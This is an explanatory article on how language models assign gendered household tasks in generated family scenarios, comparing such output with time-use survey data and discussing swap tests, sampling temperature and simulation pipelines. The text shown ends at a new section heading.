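# Stereotyped family roles in households generated by language models

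## What is a stereotyped family role in generated text?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can invent a family on request, including its members' names, ages, jobs, daily schedules and household chores. A stereotyped family role is a household task that the model gives to a family member because of gender, as when it repeatedly has mothers cook and fathers fix things. The made-up scene below contains several possible examples.

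> It is Tuesday evening. Laura starts a pasta sauce while her daughter Emma lays the table. Daniel tightens a loose cupboard door, then sits down with their son Max to go over his fractions. After dinner Laura clears the plates, Emma dries them and Max plays a video game.

A household scenario is a generated text or schedule like this one, in which family members do things at home. Each pairing of a person with an activity is a role assignment. Laura cooks and clears up, and Daniel does the repair and the teaching. Max gets help with his homework and then some free time, while Emma helps with the meal twice and nobody asks whether she has homework.

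Real model output can look much the same. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Language Models for Household Energy Modeling* (Takrouri, Cuadrado and Takáč, 2025) includes a winter weekday schedule that Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 wrote for an American father, mother, son and daughter. At four, the father commutes home and relaxes while the mother cooks dinner. At five, he helps the son with homework and the daughter spends time with her mother. At seven, the mother cleans up. She does four hours of chores that day and no paid work. But the researchers' instructions gave "Father helps Son with homework" as an example of a realistic interaction, so the model may have copied at least that detail from them.

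### Models, prompts, personas and synthetic data

A language model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. The University of Edinburgh's *Gendered by Design* explains that a program good at finding patterns in text also picks up the stereotypes there, such as the male doctor and the female nurse.

MBIE, New Zealand's business ministry, defines a prompt in its *Artificial Intelligence glossary* as the user's input, the words that convey what the output should do or be. It can be one line or several pages. Prompts for making data usually specify a topic, format, audience or task, according to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026). The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, which in a family scene often includes who does the dishes.

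A persona is a short description of a simulated person. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, give the example of a 27-year-old data analyst in Manhattan who plays basketball and taps his feet when concentrating. *The Personality Trap* (2026) uses a template with fields for name, age, gender, sexual orientation and race, plus a written biography. Either a person or a model can write the persona. Li and colleagues compared personas sampled only from US census data with personas to which a model had added increasing amounts of detail. The more the model wrote, the further the simulated opinions drifted from real ones, until in one simulation of the 2024 presidential election every state voted Democratic. The experiment used models from 2024 and concerned votes rather than chores, but it shows that bias can enter through the persona, before the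 model simulates any household behavior.

Synthetic data is artificial data that stands in for records of real people or events. Under the definition used by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, it also replicates the patterns and statistical properties of real data. Families written by a language model may not do this, because generating a thousand households doesn't guarantee that they divide the housework as a thousand real ones do.

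### When a traditional family is evidence of bias

People use the word "bias" for at least two different findings about generated families, and sometimes for something that is no finding at all.

Laura and Daniel's evening alone is not evidence of bias. Many real families have evenings like it, and a model that could never write one would be inaccurate. It is also only one of many scenarios a model could generate, and anyone who wanted to prove a point about fathers and homework could pick an example that suited it. Takrouri and colleagues' samples, for instance, include a Swedish single mother who helps her son with his homework and an American mother who does the same.

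If a model generates 1,000 evenings and the mother cooks in 960 of them, her role share for cooking, the fraction of scenarios in which she does it, is 96%. Each scene may be plausible, but the collection is still lopsided. The role share describes the dataset without identifying the source of the imbalance, which may be the prompt. *WattCouncil* (Takrouri, Cuadrado and Takac, 2026) held a test household fixed to study the effect of weather on electricity use. In that household, the father works in an office and the mother has a hybrid job, partly at home. *Simulating the Resident* (Jüttner and Buchmann, 2026) tested its smart-home simulator on Alice, who works from home, and Bob, who goes to an office. Either household is fine for a demonstration, but if someone copied it a thousand times, the woman would spend more of the workday at home in every copy, regardless of the model's own tendencies.

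Stronger evidence of a stereotype would be that the tasks change when only the gender changes. A swap test checks for this by generating the same scenario twice, with the names or genders exchanged, and comparing who does which tasks. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on bedtime stories. It gave 16 models matched prompts that asked for a story for a daughter or for a son, across 35 country settings and 12 narrators, such as a parent, and analysed 62,873 stories. Stories for sons had more agency (roughly, characters who act and decide) and less communion (warmth and connection with others). The study measured the tone of stories, not the division of chores, but because the prompts matched, the difference is hard to attribute to anything other than the child's gender.

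The same idea applies to single sentences. The University of Edinburgh's page describes a test with over 3,500 sentence pairs. In one pair, a woman and a man each say, "I vacuumed the entire house." Across 30 European languages, the 24 models tested linked women most strongly with neatness, beauty and empathy. Larger models showed stronger stereotypes than smaller ones.

A lopsided dataset and a failed swap test can occur separately. For example, a model might always give the cooking to whichever parent gets home first. It passes the swap test because the first parent home still cooks when the parents' genders are exchanged. But if the mother gets home first in every prompt, she cooks in every scenario. Another model might assign tasks by gender, and so fail the test, yet produce about the same overall shares as real families, because real families don't split tasks evenly either. A claim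 that generated households are "biased" is therefore incomplete unless it names the test that supports it.

### Representational harm, and what to compare roles with

Many discussions of stereotyped text use the idea of representational harm, which is usually said to arise when a system shows some social groups in a less favourable light, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. Being refused a loan is a different kind of harm, because the person loses something concrete. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) starts from the usual definition and makes it more precise by separating a system's behaviour from its effect in the world. Stereotyping is a behaviour that treats the members of a group as like one another and unlike outsiders, and makes the shared trait a sign of really belonging. The harm is the effect of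 that behaviour, which is to fix a harmful social hierarchy more firmly in place.

On their account, a stereotype can be neutral or flattering as well as insulting. This fits family scenes well, since the mother who cooks is usually patient, warm and good at it. Their framework does not measure how much harm a given set of households does. They hold that output can entrench a hierarchy as soon as a system produces it, before it has changed anyone's beliefs. This claim is easier to accept for a bedtime story than for a table of kilowatt-hours that only another program will read, where inaccuracy may be the more pressing worry.

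In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) define bias in simulations of people as systematic inaccuracy about particular groups. They show that avoiding a stereotype can make a simulation more or less accurate. About 90% of Fortune 500 executives in 2024 were men, so a simulation with equal numbers of male and female executives would be inaccurate. Pharmacists in the United States used to be mostly men but are now 60% women, so a simulation that followed the old stereotype would also be inaccurate.

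Any such judgement needs a reference distribution, which is the set of role shares found in real families. It usually comes from time-use surveys, in which people record what they did during a day. Some studies use a substitute. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who most often does each of 22 jobs and household activities in their country. The answers measure what people believe about others, but across the eight household comparisons the team could check, they had a correlation of 0.94 with outside surveys.

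The target distribution is the set of role shares that a dataset's maker decides the dataset should have. It may match the reference distribution, which is based on evidence about real families, or deliberately differ from it. A grid planner who wants to know when ovens go on has reason to copy real families. A publisher of picture books may prefer that fathers cook half the dinners, whatever surveys find. When the two distributions differ, a dataset can match one and miss the other.

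Amplification means that a generated role share is more lopsided than the reference distribution. If mothers cook dinner in 65% of real families and 90% of generated ones (both figures invented), the model has amplified the pattern by 25 percentage points. An early version of the measure comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, who studied programs that label photographs. For an activity such as cooking, they computed

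share of women = (cooking images with a woman) / (cooking images with a woman + cooking images with a man)

once in the training images and once in the program's output. In their worked example the share goes from 0.66 to 0.84. The program had made an existing imbalance worse.

Zhao and colleagues compared output with training data, whereas Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared it with official employment figures. They subtracted the real percentage of women in an occupation from the percentage in pictures by four Stable Diffusion image generators, released between 2022 and 2024. Women are 48% of American scientists but were 1 to 18% of the generated ones, a clear case of amplification. Social workers are 82% women in reality but were 22% women in the output of one version. Gupta and Brown count this as an amplification gap too, but "reversal" is the better word because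 the imbalance changed direction rather than grew, a distinction that will matter for cooks.

Whether generated text counts as stereotyped can depend on what it is compared with. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared a small open model, OLMo 7B, with its own training text. The basic version under-represented women across occupations even more than the training text did, while versions trained further to follow instructions showed women substantially more often. Neither result establishes whether the output was close to real workplaces, because the training text is not a count of who holds which jobs.

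### Asking a model and letting it write

The two common ways to find out what a model associates with men and women can give different results for the same task.

Researchers can ask a model directly who usually does a given activity, a method some papers call explicit elicitation. Kazemi and colleagues asked models the same question they had asked people, about who most often does a given activity in a given country, and scored each answer from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women).

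In open generation, or implicit elicitation, the prompt never mentions gender. The same team asked for a piece of media, such as a short video or a film, in which an American, Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian person performs the activity. They then recorded the main character's gender, scoring a script +2 for a woman, −2 for a man, and 0 if the gender was unclear or there was no single main character.

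A direct question calls for a judgement about a whole population, so a model can answer "mostly women, but increasingly men". A scene needs a particular person at the stove. A model could sensibly answer that women do most of the cooking and then write a woman cooking in every scene, which would turn "most" into "all". Oddly, Kazemi and colleagues found that the average score moved 0.72 points towards men when the eight models went from answering to writing.

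Open generation is the closer test for synthetic households, because dataset makers ask for scenes and schedules and rarely for opinions about who cooks. The match is imperfect because a video with one main character doesn't involve a choice between a mother and a father who are both at home.

### Who generates families, and which ones the studies leave out

Most people who generate households want a substitute for data that is hard to get. Jüttner and Buchmann point out that recording a real smart home is slow, expensive and intrusive, since it means watching people for a long time in their most private rooms. Takrouri and colleagues say that privacy rules and costs also make detailed household records scarce in electricity research. *Realistic Synthetic Household Data Generation at Scale* (Singh, Idrees and Dauhajre, 2026) presents a generator of homes and daily routines, built at Amazon's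 hardware laboratory, Lab126, for training and testing household robots. A researcher describes a resident's career, hobbies and fitness habits in ordinary language, and the description influences what the resident does all day.

Transport and planning researchers also use language models to simulate people and households. *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models* (2025) builds personas from census and land-use data for places that lack a good local travel survey. *Spatial-Knowledge-Graph-Grounded LLM Agents for Neighborhood Livability Evaluation* (2026) generates household schedules to judge how well a neighbourhood serves its residents. In its simulations, someone had to accompany the infant or the school-age child on every trip. Choosing which parent goes assigns a family role, and it affects whose day the neighbourhood appears to suit. Social scientists simulate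 survey respondents for pilot studies, and families ask models for stories. The harm a stereotype does depends on the use. It may misplace the evening peak in a simulation of electricity demand, or a story may teach a six-year-old that women belong in the kitchen.

The research on stereotypes covers only some of these families. Most studies count two genders. Kazemi and colleagues did so because the statistics they compare with are built that way, and they acknowledge that this does not reflect many people's lives. Most studies also work in English, as do nearly all bias tests, according to the University of Edinburgh's page. This matters because, outside the United States, Kazemi and colleagues found the shift towards men mainly when they prompted in local languages such as Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. With English prompts, the shift was much smaller and not statistically significant. *StereoTales*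 (2026), by contrast, uses ten languages, allows characters to be non-binary, and includes a family dinner among its 36 story situations.

The usual assumption that a household has a mother and a father who could each do the task is also a limitation. *Insidious by Design* (2026) examined model-generated stories about characters with different racial backgrounds. In those about Black male characters, the father was frequently absent, dead or vanished before the story began, which left one parent to do all the emotional work. A count of how often mothers and fathers share a task would miss this because the father never appears.

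## How do language models build a household, and where are roles decided?

Programs that generate households usually call a language model several times, and each call builds on text from the one before. The model can assign family roles in any of these calls. The published designs, prompts and short demonstrations in this section show where a model could assign a task by gender, but not how often models do so.

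Jüttner and Buchmann's smart-home simulator is the clearest example, because they print the prompts for three of its four stages. The simulator describes the residents, narrates part of their day, turns the narrative into commands for real devices, and updates the descriptions before the next part of the day.

### Alice and Bob's morning, stage by stage

A researcher first sets five features of the household: the residents' work routines, the period to simulate, how the residents get along, the devices they own, and the surroundings, such as a small flat in winter. Names and pronouns also indicate gender, which is not one of the five features. In the demonstration, Alice works from home and Bob commutes. The researchers call Bob "he" when they describe him getting up at six, eating breakfast and leaving by half past eight.

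In the first stage, the model, OpenAI's gpt-5.4, turns each description into a "persona memory card", a summary of the resident's schedule, habits and preferences. Bob's card records that he likes a bright, fast start, with the bedroom lamp at brightness 60. A model that associates women with housework could give Alice a habit of tidying the kitchen because of her name. The jobs the researchers assigned probably matter more, because whoever is at home at ten in the morning is the obvious person to run the vacuum cleaner. If the researchers had left the jobs blank, the model would have chosen who stayed at home, and the rest of the day's activities would have depended on that choice.

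In the second stage, the residents' activities have to fit together for the first time. The model receives both cards and describes what Alice and Bob do between 06:00 and 10:00, taking into account who is at home and "relevant social constraints". Jüttner and Buchmann give the example of a resident who keeps the room dim so as not to wake the other. In such cases, the model determines which resident accommodates the other.

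They also forbid words like "might", "may" and "if", because a device such as a lamp can't carry out an uncertain instruction. As a side effect, the model can't leave open who does a task. Instead of writing "Alice or Bob will start the vacuum", it has to choose one of them, so even a slight leaning in the model comes out as a definite act by a particular person.

In the single reported run, Bob turned up the heating when he woke. His device use was concentrated just before he left, while Alice's was spread across the morning. Their jobs are enough to explain that difference in timing. A gender-swap test that kept the jobs and times fixed could show whether gender contributed anything.

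The third stage converts the narrative into records with six fields: time, resident, device, action, value and intent. One record has Bob turning on the bedroom lamp at 06:00 to "get dressed quickly". The model is allowed to extract only what the narrative contains, so this stage shouldn't create new roles, but it can lose them. The flat's eight devices include kitchen lights and a robot vacuum but no oven or washing machine. If Alice cooked porridge, the records might show only a kitchen light, and if she helped a child with reading, they might show nothing. Checking the roles therefore requires keeping the narrative as well as the device records.

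The resident field is still useful, because some datasets have nothing like it. In *Synthetic User Behavior Sequence Generation with Large Language Models for Smart Homes*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have a model rewrite real device logs for new circumstances. When the season changes from spring to winter, for example, the model removes the fan and adds a heater and more television. Each entry consists of a time, a device and a setting, with nothing to identify a person, so nobody can calculate role shares from the data, however unequal the roles in the household are.

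In the fourth stage, the model would summarise any changes in the residents' routines and preferences, and the new cards would replace the old ones. Jüttner and Buchmann did not run this stage, which they adapted from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). That paper used a 2023 version of ChatGPT to run 25 characters in a simulated town. Park and colleagues wrote each character's starting paragraph themselves. In one, John Lin keeps a pharmacy, his wife Mei is a professor and their son Eddy studies music. Each phrase became a memory, and the program then added what the characters did and saw. To plan a character's next action, it selected memories that were recent, important and relevant to the situation. Two or three times a day, it also had the model draw general conclusions, which became memories too. For instance, the model concluded from a student's hours of reading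 and writing that he was dedicated to his research.

The same process could turn a chance event into a family role. Suppose the model happens to have Laura cook on Monday, and the evening's summary records that Laura enjoys cooking for her family. On Tuesday the model plans from that summary and has her cook again. Neither team tested this with housework.

When households stick with their first cook, mothers' share of the cooking across the whole dataset doesn't necessarily rise. If the first cook is the mother in 65% of households, and every household keeps its first cook, mothers still cook 65% of all the dinners that week, but no family takes turns. The overall share would rise only if memories of mothers cooking became habits more easily than memories of fathers cooking, which is plausible but needs a separate test.

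### Other household generators

Takrouri and colleagues leave more of the family to the model. They ask it for five types of family in each of six countries, and it returns lists such as "Father, Mother, Son, Daughter". The people have no names, but their labels state their gender. Because the model chooses the members of each family, it also chooses the gender of single parents, who are mothers in both the published American and Swedish samples, for instance. The model then gives each person an activity for every hour of the day.

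Correcting an inconsistency in the output can also introduce a family role into the prompt. In early output, a father helped with homework while his son was playing video games. The researchers added an instruction to make the two activities match, which began "If the father is with his son helping him with homework". This wording added another helpful father to the prompt.

Llama 3.1 wrote 240 daily schedules for 30 families, or eight per family, enough for a weekday and a weekend day in each season. The researchers then expanded these into full years. If the mother cooks on the one winter weekday that the model wrote, she presumably cooks on all the others. The size of such a dataset can therefore mislead readers about how much evidence it holds on a family's habits, because each family's year of hourly figures is based on only eight days written by the model.

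Amazon's generator, by Singh and colleagues, also creates the house. One part designs the rooms and objects, another writes the residents' activities, and each revises its work to fit the other's. Someone who works from home gets an office. If the schedule includes laundry, the house gets a laundry basket, and a games console in the house leads to gaming in the schedule. Over five rounds, the measured similarity between the parts rose from 0.58 to 0.79. This process makes the household more coherent, but it could also entrench a stereotype. If the first draft put a console in the son's room and a sewing machine in the daughter's, later rounds could fill his evenings with gaming and hers with sewing.

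*AgentSense* (Leng, Thukral and colleagues, 2025) simulates one resident at a time, so there is no division of labour within the household. It produces artificial sensor readings for programs that recognise household activities. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, wrote 18 personas and their routines and was instructed not to include family or friends. The persona template begins with a name and "he/she". It requests variety in age, job, health and lifestyle but not in gender, so the model decides how many of the residents are women. The model could also give residents stereotyped routines, for example by having the women cook more often than the men.

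Still, a home with one resident can hide a tendency that would show up in a couple, because the resident has to do everything. In Park and colleagues' town, when a user makes the shower leak in Isabella Rodriguez's apartment, she fetches tools and tries to fix it. A simulation of people living alone can't show whether the model would still have sent her for the tools if she'd had a husband at home.

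The travel model in *Human Mobility Modeling with Household Coordination Activities under Limited Information* (Liu, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the most explicit about gender. Its prompt states the person's gender and eight other attributes, including age, employment and position in the household. The paper's example is an employed man listed as "Household head". The model plans one person's day at a time and is given the plans it has already written for the others, along with any joint activities that still lack a partner.

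The order in which the model plans each person's day can therefore affect who gets which task. If it plans the father's day first and fills it with work, the school pickup is left for the mother, and the reverse order could leave it for him. In the printed example, the model plans the male head's day after his spouse's is fixed. A fair test that swaps genders would also have to vary the planning order, or an effect of one could look like an effect of the other.

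*Spatial-Knowledge-Graph-Grounded LLM Agents for Neighborhood Livability Evaluation* has the model write the whole household's week at once, with a "lead member" and companions for each activity. The model also picks which adult escorts a child. In the one simulated week, Qiang Wu, a parent of a nine-year-old, took part in 27 accompanied trips and the other parent, Fang Wu, in 16. Qiang is more often a man's name and Fang a woman's, so a father may be doing most of the escorting. This is weak evidence because the counts include family shopping, leisure and journeys home. The records also have no field for gender, so calculating each gender's share of a role would require guessing gender from names.

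### What the researchers tested

None of these teams reports role shares by gender. They tested other things, which mattered more for their purposes.

| Generator | What the team checked | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Jüttner and Buchmann | Whether one morning's actions fitted the residents and the device list | The same morning with the names exchanged |
| Takrouri and colleagues | Whether schedules and weather looked plausible, and whether energy profiles resembled an existing dataset | Which parent did the housework |
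| Singh and colleagues | Whether changes to a persona altered the home and the routine, and whether routines resembled real ones | Changes of gender |
| Leng and colleagues | Whether the data improved activity recognition in five real homes | Any division of tasks between residents |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether activities, times and joint outings matched a US travel survey | Separate results for men and women |

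A badly stereotyped dataset could pass most of these checks. In Liu and colleagues' results, for example, GPT-4o mini's mix of activities closely matched the survey. It scored 0.023 on a scale where zero means that two distributions are identical, slightly better than the 0.031 of an established regional planning model. When one household member's plan included a shared activity, another member's plan matched it 94.1% of the time, compared with 29.4% when the model wasn't given the other plans. But two parents' schedules can match perfectly even if the mother does every pickup. The team had each simulated person's gender and a survey to compare with, but it broke down its results by students and workers and by family relationship, not by sex.

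Leng and colleagues' test is even less likely to expose a problem. Training first on the artificial data improved recognition accuracy in four of the five homes with their basic method, in one case from 69% to 76%. Using many personas instead of one raised another score, which weights rare and common activities equally, from 71.0 to 72.2. If that score barely depends on who the residents are, it probably won't drop much when all the cooks in the data are women.

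Singh and colleagues came closest to a swap test. They changed one characteristic at a time, making a resident 16 or 65, messy or organised, an early or a late sleeper, and generated 30 samples of each version. The homes and routines changed by a medium to large amount every time. The same procedure would work for gender with one more pair of values. They also compared the generated routines with the schedules of 21 real people and found a similarity of 0.60. That comparison can't replace a swap test because it measured when activities happened, and the household would contain the same two timetables if Laura and Daniel traded entire days.

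### How sampling can exaggerate a tendency

A model that represents families realistically can still produce an unrealistic dataset because of how a program picks its words. At each step, the model gives every possible next word a score, and the program converts the scores into probabilities and draws one word at random according to them. A setting called temperature, written *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely words.

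Suppose the next word must be either "Laura" or "Daniel", and whoever it is will cook dinner. With scores *z*, each name's ordinary probability is proportional to e^*z*. The program divides the scores by *T* before converting them, so the probability becomes proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), which is the old probability raised to the power 1/*T*. If Laura's ordinary probability is *p*, her new one is

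p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

With *p* = 0.65 and *T* = 0.5, the power is 2. Squaring 0.65 and 0.35 gives 0.4225 and 0.1225, so Laura's share of the total is about 0.78.

| Ordinary probability | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

If mothers cooked in 65% of real families and the model assigned that same probability, a dataset generated at *T* = 0.3 would still show mothers cooking in 89% of scenes. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which doesn't add this distortion. Temperatures above 1 bring the two probabilities closer together, but they also make unlikely words more likely throughout the text.

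The formula's assumptions often fail in real household scenarios. *p* is the model's probability for this prompt at this point in the text. It may not match the share of mothers who cook in the text the model learned from, let alone in real homes, because later training and the wording of the prompt can both change it.

The formula also covers only a single choice, while a household involves a series of them. Suppose the model first decides which parent works from home, choosing the mother with probability 0.65, and then has that parent cook with probability 0.8 (both figures are invented). At *T* = 1, mothers cook in 59% of households. At *T* = 0.5, the likelier option in each choice becomes more likely, and mothers cook in 74%. Applying the formula directly to the 59% would give only 67%.

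Other sampling settings can exclude the less likely name entirely. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely words, just enough for their combined probability to reach a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, Laura's 65% would be enough on its own, and Daniel would never cook. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of words, and keeping only one has the same result. Singh and colleagues adjust temperature, top-p and top-k to make their households more varied, which may also change who does the chores.

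In a single choice between two options, lowering the temperature makes the more likely option even more likely, but never changes which one that is. Temperature therefore probably doesn't explain the shift towards men that Kazemi and colleagues found when models went from answering questions to writing scenes. One possible cause is the text that models learn from.

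## Who does the cooking, cleaning and homework help in real families?

The 65% figure for mothers cooking dinner in the earlier examples was invented. Real figures come mostly from time-use surveys, and the United States publishes a detailed one every year. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people aged 15 and over during 2025 and asked each to list their activities in order for the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m.

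The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*, which splits the 2025 results by task and sex. The minutes are averages over everyone, including people who did none of the task that day.

| Task | Men who did it on an average day | Women who did it | Men's minutes | Women's minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing food and drink | 55.2% | 68.1% | 25 | 41 |
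| Kitchen clean-up | 16.1% | 33.5% | 5 | 13 |
| Cleaning indoors | 15.5% | 31.0% | 12 | 27 |
| Laundry | 8.4% | 23.9% | 4 | 16 |
| Lawn and garden | 11.2% | 8.9% | 16 | 8 |
| Indoor repairs and decorating | 3.5% | 2.5% | 4 | 3 |
| Outdoor repairs and decorating | 3.2% | 1.4% | 5 | 2 |
| Vehicles | 3.5% | 1.1% | 4 | 1 |
| Physical care of children at home | 8.8% | 16.6% | 5 | 12 |
| Helping children at home with homework | 1.2% | 2.8% | 1 | 2 |

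Several stereotypes are right about which sex does more of a task. Women did more of the cooking, cleaning and laundry, and men did more of the gardening, repairs and car maintenance. Women were also more than twice as likely as men to help with homework, but in the American schedule that Takrouri and colleagues published, the father was the one who helped.

Generated fathers may also do repairs too often. Men did indoor repairs or decorating on only 3.5% of days and women on 2.5%, so if a dataset has the father fixing something every other evening, its main error is how often repairs happen.

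The homework percentages are low partly because many of the people surveyed had no schoolchild at home. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in primary activities* has older figures, from 2015–19, for married parents whose youngest child was between 6 and 17. Among those with full-time jobs, 12.8% of mothers and 8.2% of fathers did something connected with a child's education, such as helping with homework, on an average day, counting weekends and holidays.

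The 2025 homework figures are also less reliable than the cooking figures. Two per cent of 6,100 diaries is only about 120, and the survey has no diaries from 30 September to 11 November, when schools were open, because of a government shutdown.

### Why surveys give different shares for the same families

Researchers can correctly report different figures for who cooks in the same families, depending on what they measure. In a hypothetical group of 100 couples who cook at home every night, the mother cooks four nights a week and the father three in 70 couples, and the other 30 do the reverse. Mothers spend 45 minutes cooking each dinner and fathers spend 30. If a researcher asks each couple who usually cooks, 70% name the mother. Mothers make 53% of the dinners and do 63% of the cooking when it is measured in minutes.

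Questions about who does more therefore tend to produce the most lopsided results. In March 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 2,242 American working parents and asked those in couples where both partners work full time who does more at home. FOX 13 News' *Majority of working parents say they take care of work-related tasks* reported that 52% said the mother does more of the parenting and 10% said the father does. In Britain, *Identifying Economic Utility and Social Norms in the Allocation of Housework* (Cavapozzi, Francesconi and Nicoletti, 2026) used data from 2010–14 on the hours both partners spent on housework. It counted a woman as doing more if she did over 55% of the couple's total, whether she did 56% or all of it. By this measure, the woman did more in over 70% of couples in which both partners had jobs.

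Anyone checking a generated dataset against real families needs a statistic that matches the dataset's format. For scenes, that is usually the percentage of days on which someone did a task. Hourly schedules can be compared with the minutes people spend on it. A model's answers to a direct question should be compared with people's answers to the same kind of question, as Kazemi and colleagues did with their four-country survey.

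### What one diary per household can't show

The American interviewers pick one person at random from each household, so the mothers and fathers in the averages come from different homes. This makes it impossible to work out how couples divide a task, even when both averages are accurate.

In 2015–19, 77.5% of married mothers with full-time jobs cooked or cleaned up the kitchen on an average day, compared with 49.1% of married fathers with full-time jobs. Suppose these mothers and fathers were married to each other. If the fathers did kitchen work only on days when their wives did too, the mother would be the only one doing it on 28.4% of days and the father on none. If their days overlapped as little as possible, the mother would be the only one on 50.9% of days and the father on 22.5%. So when only one parent did kitchen work, as in a generated scene with a single cook, that parent could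 be the mother anywhere from 69% to 100% of the time.

Another limitation of the diaries is that they record only the main activity at any given time, except for the care of children under 13. If Laura stirs a sauce while she listens to Emma read, the interviewer has to choose one as the main activity. Kotsadam, Løvgren and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Gender Kicks In* that women generally do two things at once more often than men, so the averages probably understate women's work.

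In homes with a child under 13, women had a child in their care while mainly doing something else for an average of 5.7 hours a day, and men for 4.3 hours. The difference was nearly two hours on weekdays but only about 40 minutes at weekends, so a dataset that covers only weekdays should show a less equal split than one that includes weekends.

Auditors also have to label generated scenes by the survey's rules. Making breakfast for a son counts as food preparation, not childcare, and watching television with him counts as leisure.

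### Planning and organising

Running a household also takes planning, such as noticing that the milk is running out and remembering dentist appointments. People often do this while doing something else, so time diaries miss much of it. In the American survey, women spent 11 minutes a day on household organisation and planning and men spent 5, but these figures include only planning that was the person's main activity at the time.

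Barigozzi, Biroli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Time*, surveyed 415 different-sex couples with at least one child under 11 in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna between December 2023 and December 2024. Both partners kept diaries for two days and also said who was responsible for organising things at home. Of the women, 54.7% said they were mostly or entirely responsible for organising household activities, while 42.6% of the men said their partner was. (The paper's introduction gives 63% and 52%, which don't match its detailed results.) For children's activities, the figures were 45% and 35.9%.

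Partners gave different answers about household activities in 36% of couples. In three-quarters of those disagreements, the woman rated her responsibility higher than her partner did. The answers alone don't show who was right, but the diaries give the women some support because they show women spending 2.5 hours a day on household work and men 0.8. Among those with jobs, 41% of the women and 10% of the men said they very often or always thought about organising the household while at work.

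The reference figures for who does the planning can therefore shift by 12 percentage points depending on which parent answers. Researchers can record who reminds, notices and arranges in generated narratives, but an hourly schedule hides this work much as a diary does.

### Jobs, single parents and same-sex couples

The division of labour depends heavily on which parents have jobs. When both parents worked full time in 2015–19, mothers did 66% of the cooking and kitchen clean-up, measured in minutes. When the father worked full time and the mother had no job, she did 85%. The mother in Takrouri and colleagues' schedule has no paid work and does four hours of chores. Her workload is realistic, since married mothers without jobs averaged 3.8 hours, but a model might generate too many mothers like her. Both spouses had jobs in 49% of American married-couple families in 2025, and only one spouse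 did in 23%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Families by presence and relationship of employed members and family type*.

Mothers spent about twice as long in the kitchen as fathers even when both worked full time, so jobs don't explain the whole gap. Cavapozzi and colleagues had British respondents rate imaginary households and found no evidence that women enjoy housework more. They attribute much of the imbalance to social norms. Pessin and Munger (2026), in *Beyond Text*, found such a norm in the United States by studying people's expectations rather than the housework they did. They showed 2,994 people pictures of a room and its occupant and asked who was responsible for cleaning it. Respondents assigned more of the responsibility to women, mainly when both spouses had full-time jobs.

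Household simulations often specify who works from home, and real men and women differ only modestly in this. On days they worked in 2025, 38% of employed women and 31% of employed men did at least some of their work at home. *Remote Work and Women's Labor Supply* (Di Filippo, Escobar and Facal, 2026) studied American couples with young children and found that the gap between the parents' childcare time narrowed by about 11% when husbands' occupations opened up to remote work. A simulated father who works from home should probably do more childcare than one who commutes, but still less than the mother.

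Single-parent families need to be counted separately, because a lone parent has no partner to share the work with. If a quarter of the families in a dataset have only a mother, who does the cooking, and mothers cook in 65% of the two-parent families, then mothers cook in 74% of all the families. Including single mothers raises the figure by nine points, even though the division of work within couples is the same.

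Comparing mothers with fathers doesn't work for same-sex couples. About 826,000 married couples in the United States were same-sex in 2025, or 1.3% of married-couple families. The American averages don't show them separately, and the British and Italian studies left them out. An auditor can still check whether the partner with shorter working hours does more at home, or whether the model has written one partner as the "wife".

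The American survey starts at age 15, so it has no figures on how much younger children help at home. Among 15- to 19-year-olds, girls and young women spent 59 minutes a day on household activities, while boys and young men spent 27.

### Figures for an audit

Reference figures for housework go out of date as couples change how they divide it. Science News' *Married men are doing more cleaning and laundry than in the past* reports that American wives spent 4.2 hours on traditionally feminine chores for every hour their husbands did in 2003–05, but 2.5 hours in 2022–23, so wives' share of the couple's total fell from 81% to 71%. The American Institute for Boys and Men found that among couples with a child under 6, the weekly gap between mothers and fathers in housework and childcare shrank from 18.6 hours to 14.8 after the pandemic, mostly because fathers did more.

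These figures also don't transfer well between countries. Women did 76% of the household work in the Italian couples. Among American adults living with children, women did 63% of household activities, a slightly different category. Comparing a model's Indian or Kenyan families with real ones requires survey data from those countries.

The final table shows women's share of the time spent on each task in American households with children, calculated as women's average time divided by the sum of women's and men's averages. The 2025 column covers every adult who lives with a child, including single parents and grandparents. The other columns use Bureau of Labor Statistics tables for married couples in 2015–19 in which the father worked full time. They separate families by the mother's job but predate the pandemic.

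| Task | All adults living with children, 2025 | Mother works full time, 2015–19 | Mother works part time, 2015–19 | Mother has no job, 2015–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking and kitchen clean-up | 67% | 66% | 75% | 85% |
| Cleaning, laundry and other housework | 75% | 73% | 83% | 91% |
| Lawn and garden | 18% | 17% | 26% | 37% |
| Physical care of children | 67% | 66% | 71% | 81% |
| Homework help and other education-related activities | 80% | 59% | 85% | 82% |
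| Playing with children | 55% | 51% | 58% | 66% |

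## When both parents are in the scene, who gets which task?

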